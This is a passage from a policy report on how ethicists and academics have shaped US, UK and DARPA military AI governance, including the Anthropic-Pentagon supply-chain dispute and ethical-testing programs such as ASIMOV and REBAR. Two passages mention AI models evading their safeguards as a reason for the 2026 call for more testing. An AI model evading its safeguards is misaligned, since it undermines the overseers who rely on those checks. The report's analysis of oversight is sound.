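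The declaration succeeded in spreading a norm. Dozens of governments accepted a text containing a phrase that the Defense Innovation Board had argued over in 2019. However, the declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. Its first version said that humans should keep control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that sentence before other states signed on. The Pentagon already had its own principles and directive, so the declaration added little beyond making them diplomatically harder to drop.

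### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight told contractors that the memoranda together set an "AI-first" agenda at "wartime speed". The Department of War's AI strategy (2026) begins with the aim of "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". It sets up seven projects, including one to find and test new ways of using AI in combat and another to bring AI agents into battle planning, through to the strike.

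The strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI, as Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out. It has a section on "responsible AI", whose heading includes "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In 2020 "responsible AI" had covered all five principles, but the new section is mainly about ideology. It says that diversity programs and "social ideology" have no place in the department, and it bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" that keeps them from giving "objectively truthful responses".

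Models should be truthful, and a commander who asks about enemy positions doesn't want a lecture. But the section replaces the old concern about unintended bias with a concern about deliberate tuning. Banning deliberate tuning does nothing about bias that comes from flawed data, and might make it harder to fix, since engineers often correct a skewed model by tuning it.

The strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. Such a clause lets the Pentagon use a product for any purpose the law permits, even if the supplier's own rules forbid it. A supplier could not object that a use was reckless or that its product wasn't good enough for the job.

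Hegseth did not explicitly repeal any of the older policies. Defense One warned that commanders might now interpret or ignore the Pentagon's preference for "meaningful human control" as they liked. The directive's actual standard, "appropriate" human judgment, is looser than that. The strategy also let a new board waive requirements not set by statute. The principles and the directive are both the Pentagon's own policy, so a secretary can change either one. The directive at least names the people who have to sign, and any waiver would have to be in writing.

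### The June 2026 memorandum

Five months later, on June 6, President Trump issued a more cautious national security memorandum. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that it still directed agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", but also required "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies, to assure qualities such as integrity, reliability and availability. It banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens.

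Of the five principles, only "reliable" clearly reappears in the passages Klare quotes, under nearly the same name. "Traceable" may survive in part, because it is hard to verify a system without some record of how it works. "Equitable" and "governable" have no obvious successors there. Availability, which means that a system works whenever its users need it, is almost the opposite concern from "governable", which is about being able to shut the system down.

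The "responsible" principle reappears in the memorandum in a changed form, which is more about who decides how to use AI than about who answers for what it does. The memorandum lets the government cancel contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against government policies, and Klare reads it as an attempt to keep companies from imposing their own limits.

The ban on surveillance goes beyond the five principles, which do not mention it, but it covers only what is already unlawful or unauthorized. It could still help, because officials sometimes break the law and a presidential order makes it easier to discipline them. It does not restrict surveillance that is legal only because Congress did not foresee that software could do it.

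Klare attributes the new caution to evidence of AI models evading their safeguards, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos, and the government's quarrel with that company. None of these came from the Pentagon's academic advisers. Testing also had an advantage over the other principles because it protects the people who use the weapon. The memorandum justified testing as a way "to protect American warfighters".

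How well the order to test is carried out depends on the people who do the testing. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI and autonomous systems, which turned part of the "reliable" principle into an engineering requirement. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half, to save money and reduce what he considered duplication. Congress created that office by law in 1983, so he could not close it.

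### A supplier tries to set two limits

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, wanted a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, something the Defense Innovation Board had never attempted. The facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) show that the Pentagon had accepted both limits for some time. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use prohibited both uses but allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

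In the fall of 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been one of the experts the board consulted in 2019. For three months he and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

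Anthropic's case against autonomous killing was mostly about engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet do it reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be, and that Anthropic knew best how its own models failed. His argument is close to the principle called "reliable". On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

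The Pentagon's main argument was that authority over the armed forces belongs to an elected president, not to a company nobody elected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation. A commander has good reason to worry about a supplier that might object during a battle. Amodei replied that the company had never objected to a particular operation, and before the Pentagon acted he confirmed that it had no objection to this one.

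Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to an undisputed account by an Anthropic executive, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential.

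Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. The formal notice followed in early March.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same week and published part of the text. It agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Under the contract, which cited the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the military would not use the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Amodei told his staff that the agreed safeguards were "safety theater". The text does depend heavily on a policy that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. It also shows that officials still treated the directive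 as in force seven weeks after the new strategy, and that they were more willing to repeat a limit they had set themselves than one a supplier proposed.

### Academics in court

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Academics took part mainly by filing amicus briefs, in which outsiders offer a court their arguments. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs from Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and from a group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists. Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale law professor, helped represent a group of former national security officials. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the economist Alex Imas joined a brief with several technology policy groups.

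All of them supported Anthropic. So did a group of retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The only amicus brief for the government came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. According to its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the institute argued that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage.

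None of the briefs listed in the opinion came from the Pentagon's academic advisers as a group. The judges had to decide what two procurement laws meant and whether the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions. Law professors could help with those questions, but an ethicist's view of autonomous weapons had little bearing on them. AI researchers could have helped most with the question of whether Claude was fit to control weapons, which the judges were not deciding.

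### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon on September 25.

| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A procurement law from 2010 on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
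| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Claude a supply-chain risk? | No. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has it | Yes. Restrictions built into Claude had blocked some government tasks, and the contract dispute left its reliability in doubt |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
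| Was the procedure fair? | No, the company had no chance to respond first | Yes, the company got prompt notice and a chance to respond |

The wording of the two laws explains some of the disagreement, because it is harder to call an American company with a top-secret clearance an "adversary" than a "person". But the dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that even the broader law did not fit. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic had put its limits in the contract, whereas a saboteur would hide what he was doing.

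The judges also disagreed about facts. The D.C. Circuit emphasized that Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users more than once. Lin discussed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the one built for national security work. She also found that the two disputed limits existed only in writing, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

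On free speech, the appeals court made a strong point about timing. In a long extract in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding and had won a large contract anyway. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January, and acted only when he rejected the clause.

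Lin relied on the Pentagon's own explanation. In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said "we are very close here". He seems unlikely to have done that if he feared sabotage. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but it is a weaker explanation for why Hegseth tried to stop everyone else who worked with the military from buying from the company.

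Lin's ruling barred the wider punishment but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit's ruling let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

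### What lasted

By 2026, the principles had no sponsor with both the power and the wish to enforce them. Mark Esper, the secretary who adopted them, left in November 2020, and Hicks left in January 2025. Hegseth's staff could stop using the principles without a formal repeal. The two limits in Anthropic's contract were much more specific, and the Pentagon had to fight to remove them. But the contract could bind the Pentagon only while it wanted to keep Anthropic as a supplier, and it had other suppliers.

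Directive 3000.09 held up better. It assigns duties to particular officials, and the military had written most of it for its own reasons before the outside advisers arrived. Congress has also made it harder to abandon quietly. A law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, and another, from December 2024, requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

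These laws should outlast any secretary, but they require reports and leave decisions about weapons to the Pentagon. Congress came closest to setting a limit in the nuclear weapons section of the December 2024 law, where it declared that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use these weapons. Five years earlier, the Defense Innovation Board had confined that subject to a footnote. But the section is a statement of policy, with no penalty for ignoring it.

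## What have ethicists and safety researchers achieved inside defense research programs?

Some academics have used Pentagon money to build ethical limits into weapons or into the way engineers develop them. Changing how existing weapons work takes longer than canceling a policy, which a new defense secretary can do with a memo.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has spent much of his career on military research. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014) lists DARPA, the Army and the Navy among his past funders. In 2006 the Army Research Office began paying for a three-year project to give armed robots an artificial "conscience", the term used in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009). Arkin hoped that robots might behave more humanely than soldiers under stress.

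Arkin first surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public. The typical respondent was a young Western man who liked technology, so the survey is weak evidence of public opinion. Even so, 56% of respondents thought it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to kill people, and 59% thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical.

Arkin's ethical governor is software that sits between a robot's control program and its weapons and can block an attack. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor checks each proposed attack against two lists. One contains prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's orders, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. The other contains obligations, which are orders to attack certain kinds of targets. The governor allows an attack only if it breaks no prohibition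 and at least one obligation requires it. Otherwise the robot holds its fire and reports the reason.

An attack that passes both tests must also be proportionate. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least damage. If every release point would do too much damage, it switches to a weaker weapon.

Arkin and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan tried this on a simulated drone. In one test the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy broke no prohibition, and the mission's orders required it. The governor picked a 500-pound bomb. The researchers assumed that the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying the convoy, would damage buildings within 500 feet and could hurt civilians within 2,000 feet.

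The governor rejected release points that put the hospital within the 500 feet. The convoy was a fairly unimportant target, so the researchers' table of acceptable damage ruled out hitting the apartment building too. The governor eventually found a point that spared both buildings and allowed the attack, although the people in the taxi might die.

That could be lawful, because the laws of war permit some civilian deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage. But a person had to decide how many civilian deaths an attack on a small convoy could justify, and the governor only looked up that number.

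The main objection is that recognizing a civilian or a surrender is harder than applying the rules. In the simulation, the drone already had the right labels for the convoy and the taxi. Real fighters may not wear uniforms, and a man raising his hands may be surrendering or waving to a friend. The governor had an instruction to call for troops to take surrendering enemies prisoner, but other software had to detect the surrender first. If that software labels a farmer as a fighter, the governor will apply the rules for fighters to a civilian.

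Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate recognition was a major assumption. They required the robot to reach a set level of confidence before it fired, but this requirement helps only if the software is usually right when it is confident.

The team demonstrated the governor only in simulation, and no army is known to have put it on a weapon. But in April 2009 Arkin spoke to an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots. His argument that robots could be more humane than soldiers may have spread further than his software, since anyone who wants autonomous weapons can repeat it without building a governor.

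### An ethicist at DARPA

In 2003, DARPA canceled a plan to predict political events with a futures market after critics objected publicly that traders might have an incentive to commit terrorism. The National Academies' *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014) used this case to argue that military research agencies should consider ethics early. It advised them to keep reviews "as lightweight as possible" and warned that staff could turn good policies into checklists. It also said that ethical issues "definitely are public relations problems", though much more than that.

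In 2023 DARPA asked outsiders how it should assess the ethical, legal and societal implications of its work. The Institute for Progress' *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023) suggested estimating the probability that an adversary would steal or misuse a technology, and using the estimate to help decide whether to start a program. The think tank cautioned that program managers might feel pressure to play down the risks of their own projects.

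Rebecca Crootof, the law professor who became DARPA's first ELSI scholar, relied on discussions with program teams. In her July 2024 interview with Frazier and colleagues, she said every new program was to go through an ELSI discussion while it was still taking shape, before DARPA approved it. Crootof or an outside expert would meet the manager's team and ask them to imagine that the program succeeded completely. The questions covered who would benefit, who could be harmed, who would feel threatened or want access, how the program might fail, and how someone might use it as a weapon, including against the United States.

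The team then considered what might happen during the program, soon after it and in the long run. A group developing a medical device, for example, might need to plan early for Food and Drug Administration approval.

The adviser finished by giving the team recommendations, which might include consulting a lawyer, holding a workshop with people the technology would affect, or changing the program's measures of success. Changing the measures could have a large effect, because DARPA's teams work toward them. If a low price is one of the goals, for example, engineers will try to design something cheap.

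Crootof didn't mention having any power to make a manager accept this. She said the discussion could cover whether a program was worth starting, but gave no example of one that DARPA dropped. She may have had examples she couldn't share, since most of her work was on programs that were still confidential. She wanted to change DARPA's culture, and said she would have failed if people treated the process as a worksheet to fill in.

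Crootof's best evidence came from an earlier DARPA program, which she did not name, where she had served in an ELSI working group. DARPA had planned to compare work that used the group's advice with work that did not, but the engineers liked the advice so much that they all wanted to use it, and DARPA gave up the comparison. Crootof said the team that adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet all its technical goals and continue to the next phase.

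This is encouraging, but the best team may have been the most willing to listen. The engineers also told DARPA that the recommendations were just good engineering. It would be more impressive if a team had accepted advice that made its technology less capable.

DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) presents Safe Genes as a program that made good use of advice on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI). Its researchers looked for ways to control and reverse genome editing, including gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population because nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit them. Publications from the program include an introduction to gene drives for general readers, a study of how scientists consult communities, and codes of conduct for researchers. Scientists who have never taken Pentagon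 money can also follow these codes, which can remain in use after the program ends.

Safe Genes was an easy case, though, because its purpose was already to make a dangerous technology controllable. Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy, another program that DARPA cites, was a harder case. It aimed to help troops identify hostile people in crowded cities. An ethicist might reasonably object to software judging strangers' intentions at all, and helping to improve the software would not settle that objection.

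Crootof's post was temporary. By July 2024, DARPA was interviewing candidates for the 2025 scholar position, which would start in January. Crootof expected her successor to keep some of her process and scrap the rest. Stefanie Tompkins, the director who supported the effort, left DARPA that same January. Tompkins had wanted DARPA's programs to give policymakers enough information to avoid what she called "really extreme answers", such as banning a technology outright, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024). No law required later directors to share that aim or keep filling the post.

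### Scoring weapons on ethics

In January 2024 DARPA asked for proposals for a program named after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) explains that the researchers would develop tests of how well autonomous weapons follow ethical standards, based on the Pentagon's five AI principles, and would not build weapons. DARPA hoped the tests would lead to a scale of "autonomy readiness levels", similar to the one engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how close a technology is to practical use.

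The researchers would write a scenario, such as finding a target on the ground, and then make it ethically harder in simulation. They could move civilians closer to the target, change the rules of engagement, cut the weapon's communications or have the enemy try to deceive it. By running many versions, they could find out when the weapon begins to make bad decisions.

DARPA also set two numerical goals for the tests to meet by the end of the program. A test should work in 95% of the situations it is meant to cover, and give the same score 95% of the time when someone changes minor details. A test could meet the second goal by giving the same wrong score every time. DARPA planned for a separate group of ELSI (ethical, legal and societal implications) advisers to review the scenarios and results, which might catch such errors.

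DARPA budgeted $5 million for ASIMOV in 2024 and $22 million for 2025, according to The New Republic. In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced the seven winners:

- CoVar
- Kitware
- Lockheed Martin
- RTX's research center
- Saab's American subsidiary
- Systems & Technology Research
- The University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Australia

Only one of the seven is a university, although academics also worked on other teams. Saab said it co-led its team with MIT, and ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reported that Arizona State University was working with UNSW.

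RTX, formerly Raytheon, and Lockheed Martin are among the world's largest weapons makers. A philosopher on a losing team told The New Republic that paying Raytheon to work out the ethics of AI weapons sounded like a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Weapons makers know how their systems work, but they also have an interest in tests that their products can pass. DARPA planned for a government team to check the results.

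T. J. Klausutis, the program manager, admitted that DARPA didn't know whether its goal was "even possible".

By 2026 the program seems to have produced at least one working test, described in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). *REBAR* does not name ASIMOV, but DARPA funded the work and the paper uses the program's vocabulary. The team includes people from Kitware and from Duality, a simulation company that had announced it was joining ASIMOV alongside Kitware and CoVar (Duality AI, 2025).

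REBAR divides the five principles into 135 things that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. It also rates how difficult the test conditions make each one. In one example, rain, fog, altitude and the time of day all affect how hard it is to see a vehicle. The researchers use the lowest rating for the whole test, so if the rain rates 20 and everything else rates higher, the test rates 20. They did this to avoid giving a drone too much credit, but it means that thick fog on a day with hardly any rain counts as easy.

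A drone that passes a test gets the test's difficulty rating as its score. A second number, confidence, measures how often the drone passed. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a system that passes two items, rated 30 and 80, gets the lower rating, 30, as its combined score. If it fails the easier item on its next run, its combined score rises to 80 because the failed item no longer counts, while its confidence drops from 100% to 50%. A buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the run with the failure.

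The researchers tried REBAR on a simple drone program they had written, using 215 versions of a mission to find military targets. The drone was good at recognizing both bystanders and enemies, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in the easier versions. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should use the drone where civilians are likely to be.

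Arkin's team gave a robot rules for restraint but only assumed that it could recognize civilians. This drone could recognize them but lacked restraint, which a governor might have supplied. But the simulated bystanders were much easier to deal with than real people, since none of them was a fighter trying to surrender.

Much of what REBAR counts as ethical difficulty is poor visibility. The researchers also varied how many civilians were present and how close they were to the target, which is nearer to a moral problem, but DARPA had also asked for deception and dilemmas under the laws of war. The researchers acknowledge that a simulation can't test whether a physical off switch works, so it leaves out an important part of the "governable" principle.

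*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025), by three UNSW researchers, addresses a later step: combining several ethical measures into one number. It assumes somebody has already found good ways to measure each ethical attribute, which is the problem ASIMOV was meant to solve. The work had some Pentagon funding, but the paper does not say whether it came from ASIMOV.

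In their example, an autonomous weapon might operate in two kinds of situation. They scored each on how strongly military need favored an attack and how far ethical considerations permitted one. The first situation scored 15 for military need and 4 for ethics, and the second scored 8 and 10. When they calculated the weights from simulations alone, military need received 54% of the weight, and the weapon seemed better suited to the first situation. Another method, which also took account of an expert's expectations, gave ethics 93% of the weight, and the weapon then seemed better suited to the second.

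Akay and colleagues give less weight to measures that vary little between scenarios. They write that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should matter less to the decision. This makes sense when choosing between attacks that would all kill many people, but it could hide the best reason for not attacking. In their plan, a commander makes the final choice from a few options, but they add that a weapon could use the same method to decide for itself whether to fire.

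Peter Asaro, who helped write the academics' letter against Project Maven, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative". He said people develop moral character over a lifetime by making some bad decisions and learning from them, which is different from a computer practicing a task billions of times.

The UNSW example supports him on overall scores, because whoever chooses the weighting method largely settles the ethical question. But testers can count how often a drone endangers bystanders without measuring its character, and an army could use that count to reject the drone. Crootof offered a more modest defense, that it would be useful to find out whether computers can capture ethics. Neither REBAR's developers nor the UNSW researchers report that the Pentagon has used their scores to approve, reject or redesign a weapon.

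### Explanation, robustness and assurance

Other DARPA programs have tried to make AI more dependable without trying to measure ethics. Explainable AI, which began in 2017, paid teams, mostly from universities, to help people understand why a system had reached a decision. DARPA's managers later reported that users liked the explanations but performed better with them only on some tasks. Assured Autonomy, started under Sandeep Neema, an engineer from Vanderbilt University, looked for ways to keep checking a system that learns after it enters service. A third program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), studied how to defend AI from images and other inputs that an enemy has altered to fool it.

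A more recent program, Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions, addresses automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer too much. Crootof had criticized the habit of adding a human supervisor to a risky system and treating the problem as solved. She particularly liked this program because it looks for "speed bumps" that make people think before they accept a chatbot's answer. If the bumps are too annoying, people will switch to a chatbot without them. Jeremy Davis, a University of Georgia philosopher who applied to ASIMOV, warned that in wartime a soldier might excuse a killing by saying the computer told him to do it.

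Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon uses this research. GARD's teams released free software for testing AI against attacks, and in 2024 DARPA was passing some of the program's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. These tools could help the military find weak systems before using them. This evidence is less direct than the results of Fisher's helicopter test. Nobody has published a comparable test of a fielded AI weapon before and after adopting these programs' results.

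### Whose idea of safety?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, worry that AI companies are weakening military safety standards by changing what "safety" means. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, contrasts the companies' approach with an older one from nuclear engineering.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, believed that engineers could calculate the risk of a reactor, but that in a democracy society, not engineers, should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought was similar to the risks of ordinary life.

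Once there is a limit, engineers have to show that a particular machine meets it in a particular use. They often use a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence. Under the strictest of four common levels, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

AI companies usually use "safety" to mean other things, such as whether a model follows people's intentions or has dangerous abilities. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that the companies have adopted the older safety terms but use them less precisely. For example, Google DeepMind proposed using a safety case to help set a target, when a safety case is supposed to prove that a system meets one. Other companies promise in their frameworks to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it or giving a probability.

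The two researchers think military buyers may mistake this for the older kind of evidence and approve unsafe systems, especially if the buyers believe they are in an arms race with China. The researchers point out that aviation regulators certify a specific design against specific requirements. A language model's score on general puzzles gives a commander little evidence of whether it can safely help choose targets.

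REBAR avoids that mistake because it tests one drone on one kind of mission. But it sets no limit on how often a drone may endanger bystanders, and users can adjust what counts as difficult. The Pentagon would have to choose the limit and could choose a lax one.

One reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that the older methods work best when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail. General-purpose AI models fail in ways their developers did not expect, and broad tests can find dangers that engineers should add to the list. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that such tests can be useful but object to substituting them for engineering evidence.

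The companies' idea of safety probably hasn't replaced the older one either. Hegseth's reasons for cutting the operational testing office were unrelated to how AI companies define safety. The June 2026 memorandum then called for more testing, partly in response to models evading their safeguards, a kind of danger that Khlaaf and Myers West had treated as speculative.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is another counterexample, because the company's argument about Claude's reliability was close to a traditional safety engineer's. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that, even so, a company was deciding how much risk to accept. Starr wanted the public and its representatives to make that decision, but Congress has mostly left it to the Pentagon.

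## Do academic advisers have more influence outside the United States?

Like American academic advisers, those in Britain, Australia, France and Germany can't stop a military AI project. But they work under different rules about who drafts policy and who may read the advice, so comparing them can suggest what makes advice influential.

### Britain's ethics panel

The British Ministry of Defence first convened its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in March 2021. The ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) lists fifteen members, at least six of whom held university posts. They included Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute and David Whetham, a professor of military ethics at King's College London. Nick Colosimo was a visiting professor who also worked for the arms maker BAE Systems. The ministry also invited a critic, Richard Moyes of Article 36. The Defense Innovation Board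 had borrowed from his work on "meaningful human control".

In the United States, outsiders drafted the AI principles and officials edited them, whereas in Britain officials wrote the drafts and the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics advisory panel criticized them. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) attribute many comments to particular members, so we can compare what these members asked for with what the ministry published fifteen months later.

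| What members said in March 2021 | What the ministry published in June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Taddeo, Moyes and others disliked a principle called "humanity". Moyes thought it unclear and too close to the laws of war | "Human-centricity", a duty to assess how a system affects people |
| Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on exchange at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wanted this principle to mention military necessity | It does |
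| Taddeo wanted moral responsibility to underpin accountability | "Accountability" became "responsibility", and accountability follows from it |
| Moyes and Ekelhof wanted to separate accountability from human control | Both are still in one principle |
| Colosimo wanted thresholds for how much failure is acceptable | "Acceptable performance parameters", with no figures |

The members got several wording changes, but not a separate principle on human control or any thresholds, which would have been harder for the ministry to satisfy.

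The panel wasn't solely responsible for the changes, because the ministry consulted more than a hundred experts and worked with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. But officials returned after 25 days with a draft they said was based on the panel's feedback, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's minutes of the second meeting. Members then asked whether the first principle could cover environmental damage and whether there might be a duty to develop AI that leads to more ethical outcomes. The final text mentions environmental effects and says there may be a "strong ethical case" for such systems. This is better evidence of influence over wording than the American principles provide, since the Pentagon dropped Danny Hillis's amendment on shutdown.

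The panel had much less to do with weapons. The ministry acknowledged in 2022 that it had not involved the panel in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety. That policy required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, which could mean supervising the weapon in real time or only setting its limits in advance. The panel discussed this standard in July 2022, three weeks after the ministry published it.

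In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the UK government to extend the panel's work to autonomous weapons immediately. The government replied in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) that the panel's terms of reference already covered the subject. The terms did cover it, but the ministry had made its policy on autonomous weapons without consulting the panel.

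The government also refused the committee's request to define autonomous weapons. It feared that people would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some of these weapons. In 2022 Britain had said it did not intend to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, but without a definition it is hard to tell which weapons that rules out.

### Secrecy, money and access

The UK Ministry of Defence at first kept its AI ethics panel's advice private. Under the *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel Terms of Reference* (2020), members could talk publicly about military AI in general but not about the panel's discussions, and the ministry would not publish the minutes.

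Members objected to this. Taddeo told the Lords committee in 2023 that the need for more transparency "is mentioned whenever we meet", according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023). Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, then obtained the minutes through a freedom of information request and posted them online that August. In September the ministry agreed to publish the minutes of future meetings, and by May 2024 it had released the earlier ones, with some passages blacked out.

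The timing suggests that pressure from Parliament and campaigners achieved what two years of private requests had not.

The UK Ministry of Defence was slower to disclose the interests of its AI Ethics Advisory Panel's own members. Its 2020 terms promised to publish any conflicts of interest, but in May 2024 officials still had not compiled a list. In July 2022 the members preferred to stay an informal "community of expertise", which they thought would protect their independence. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2022) record that formal policymaking powers would have required them to declare their links to companies.

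Some panel members had financial ties to the UK Ministry of Defence. Taddeo received research money from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which is part of the ministry. In 2024 Whetham's team at King's won a competitive Dstl contract to develop a training tool on AI ethics. He presented the project to the panel that September, according to the ministry's minutes, so his colleagues knew about it.

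The tool is a set of cards with questions and case studies for people who develop military AI. Dstl hopes the cards will start discussions within project teams. They are one of the few tools a panel member has made for engineers, but there is no published evidence that they have changed a system.

Taddeo criticized the ministry in front of Parliament despite her funding. She said the panel had so far only commented on drafts, and that a meeting of an hour and a half "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. She thought the panel was a good first step but wanted another body "with a stick", able to review or veto operations. The ministry instead made its own officials responsible for applying the principles.

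In 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive called *Dependable Artificial Intelligence*, which requires every team that develops or uses AI to assess the ethical risks. A team begins with a short set of questions. If it finds a medium risk or worse, it should consult specialists, and high risks need approval from more senior people. The Pentagon has a similar toolkit, but using it is voluntary.

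The panel had commented on earlier plans for putting the principles into practice. But the UK Ministry of Defence had already issued the directive internally when it briefed the panel in May 2024. According to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), officials wanted advice on carrying it out "rather than taking feedback on the text". The directive is probably the most important British rule on the subject, and the minutes don't show that the academics changed any of it.

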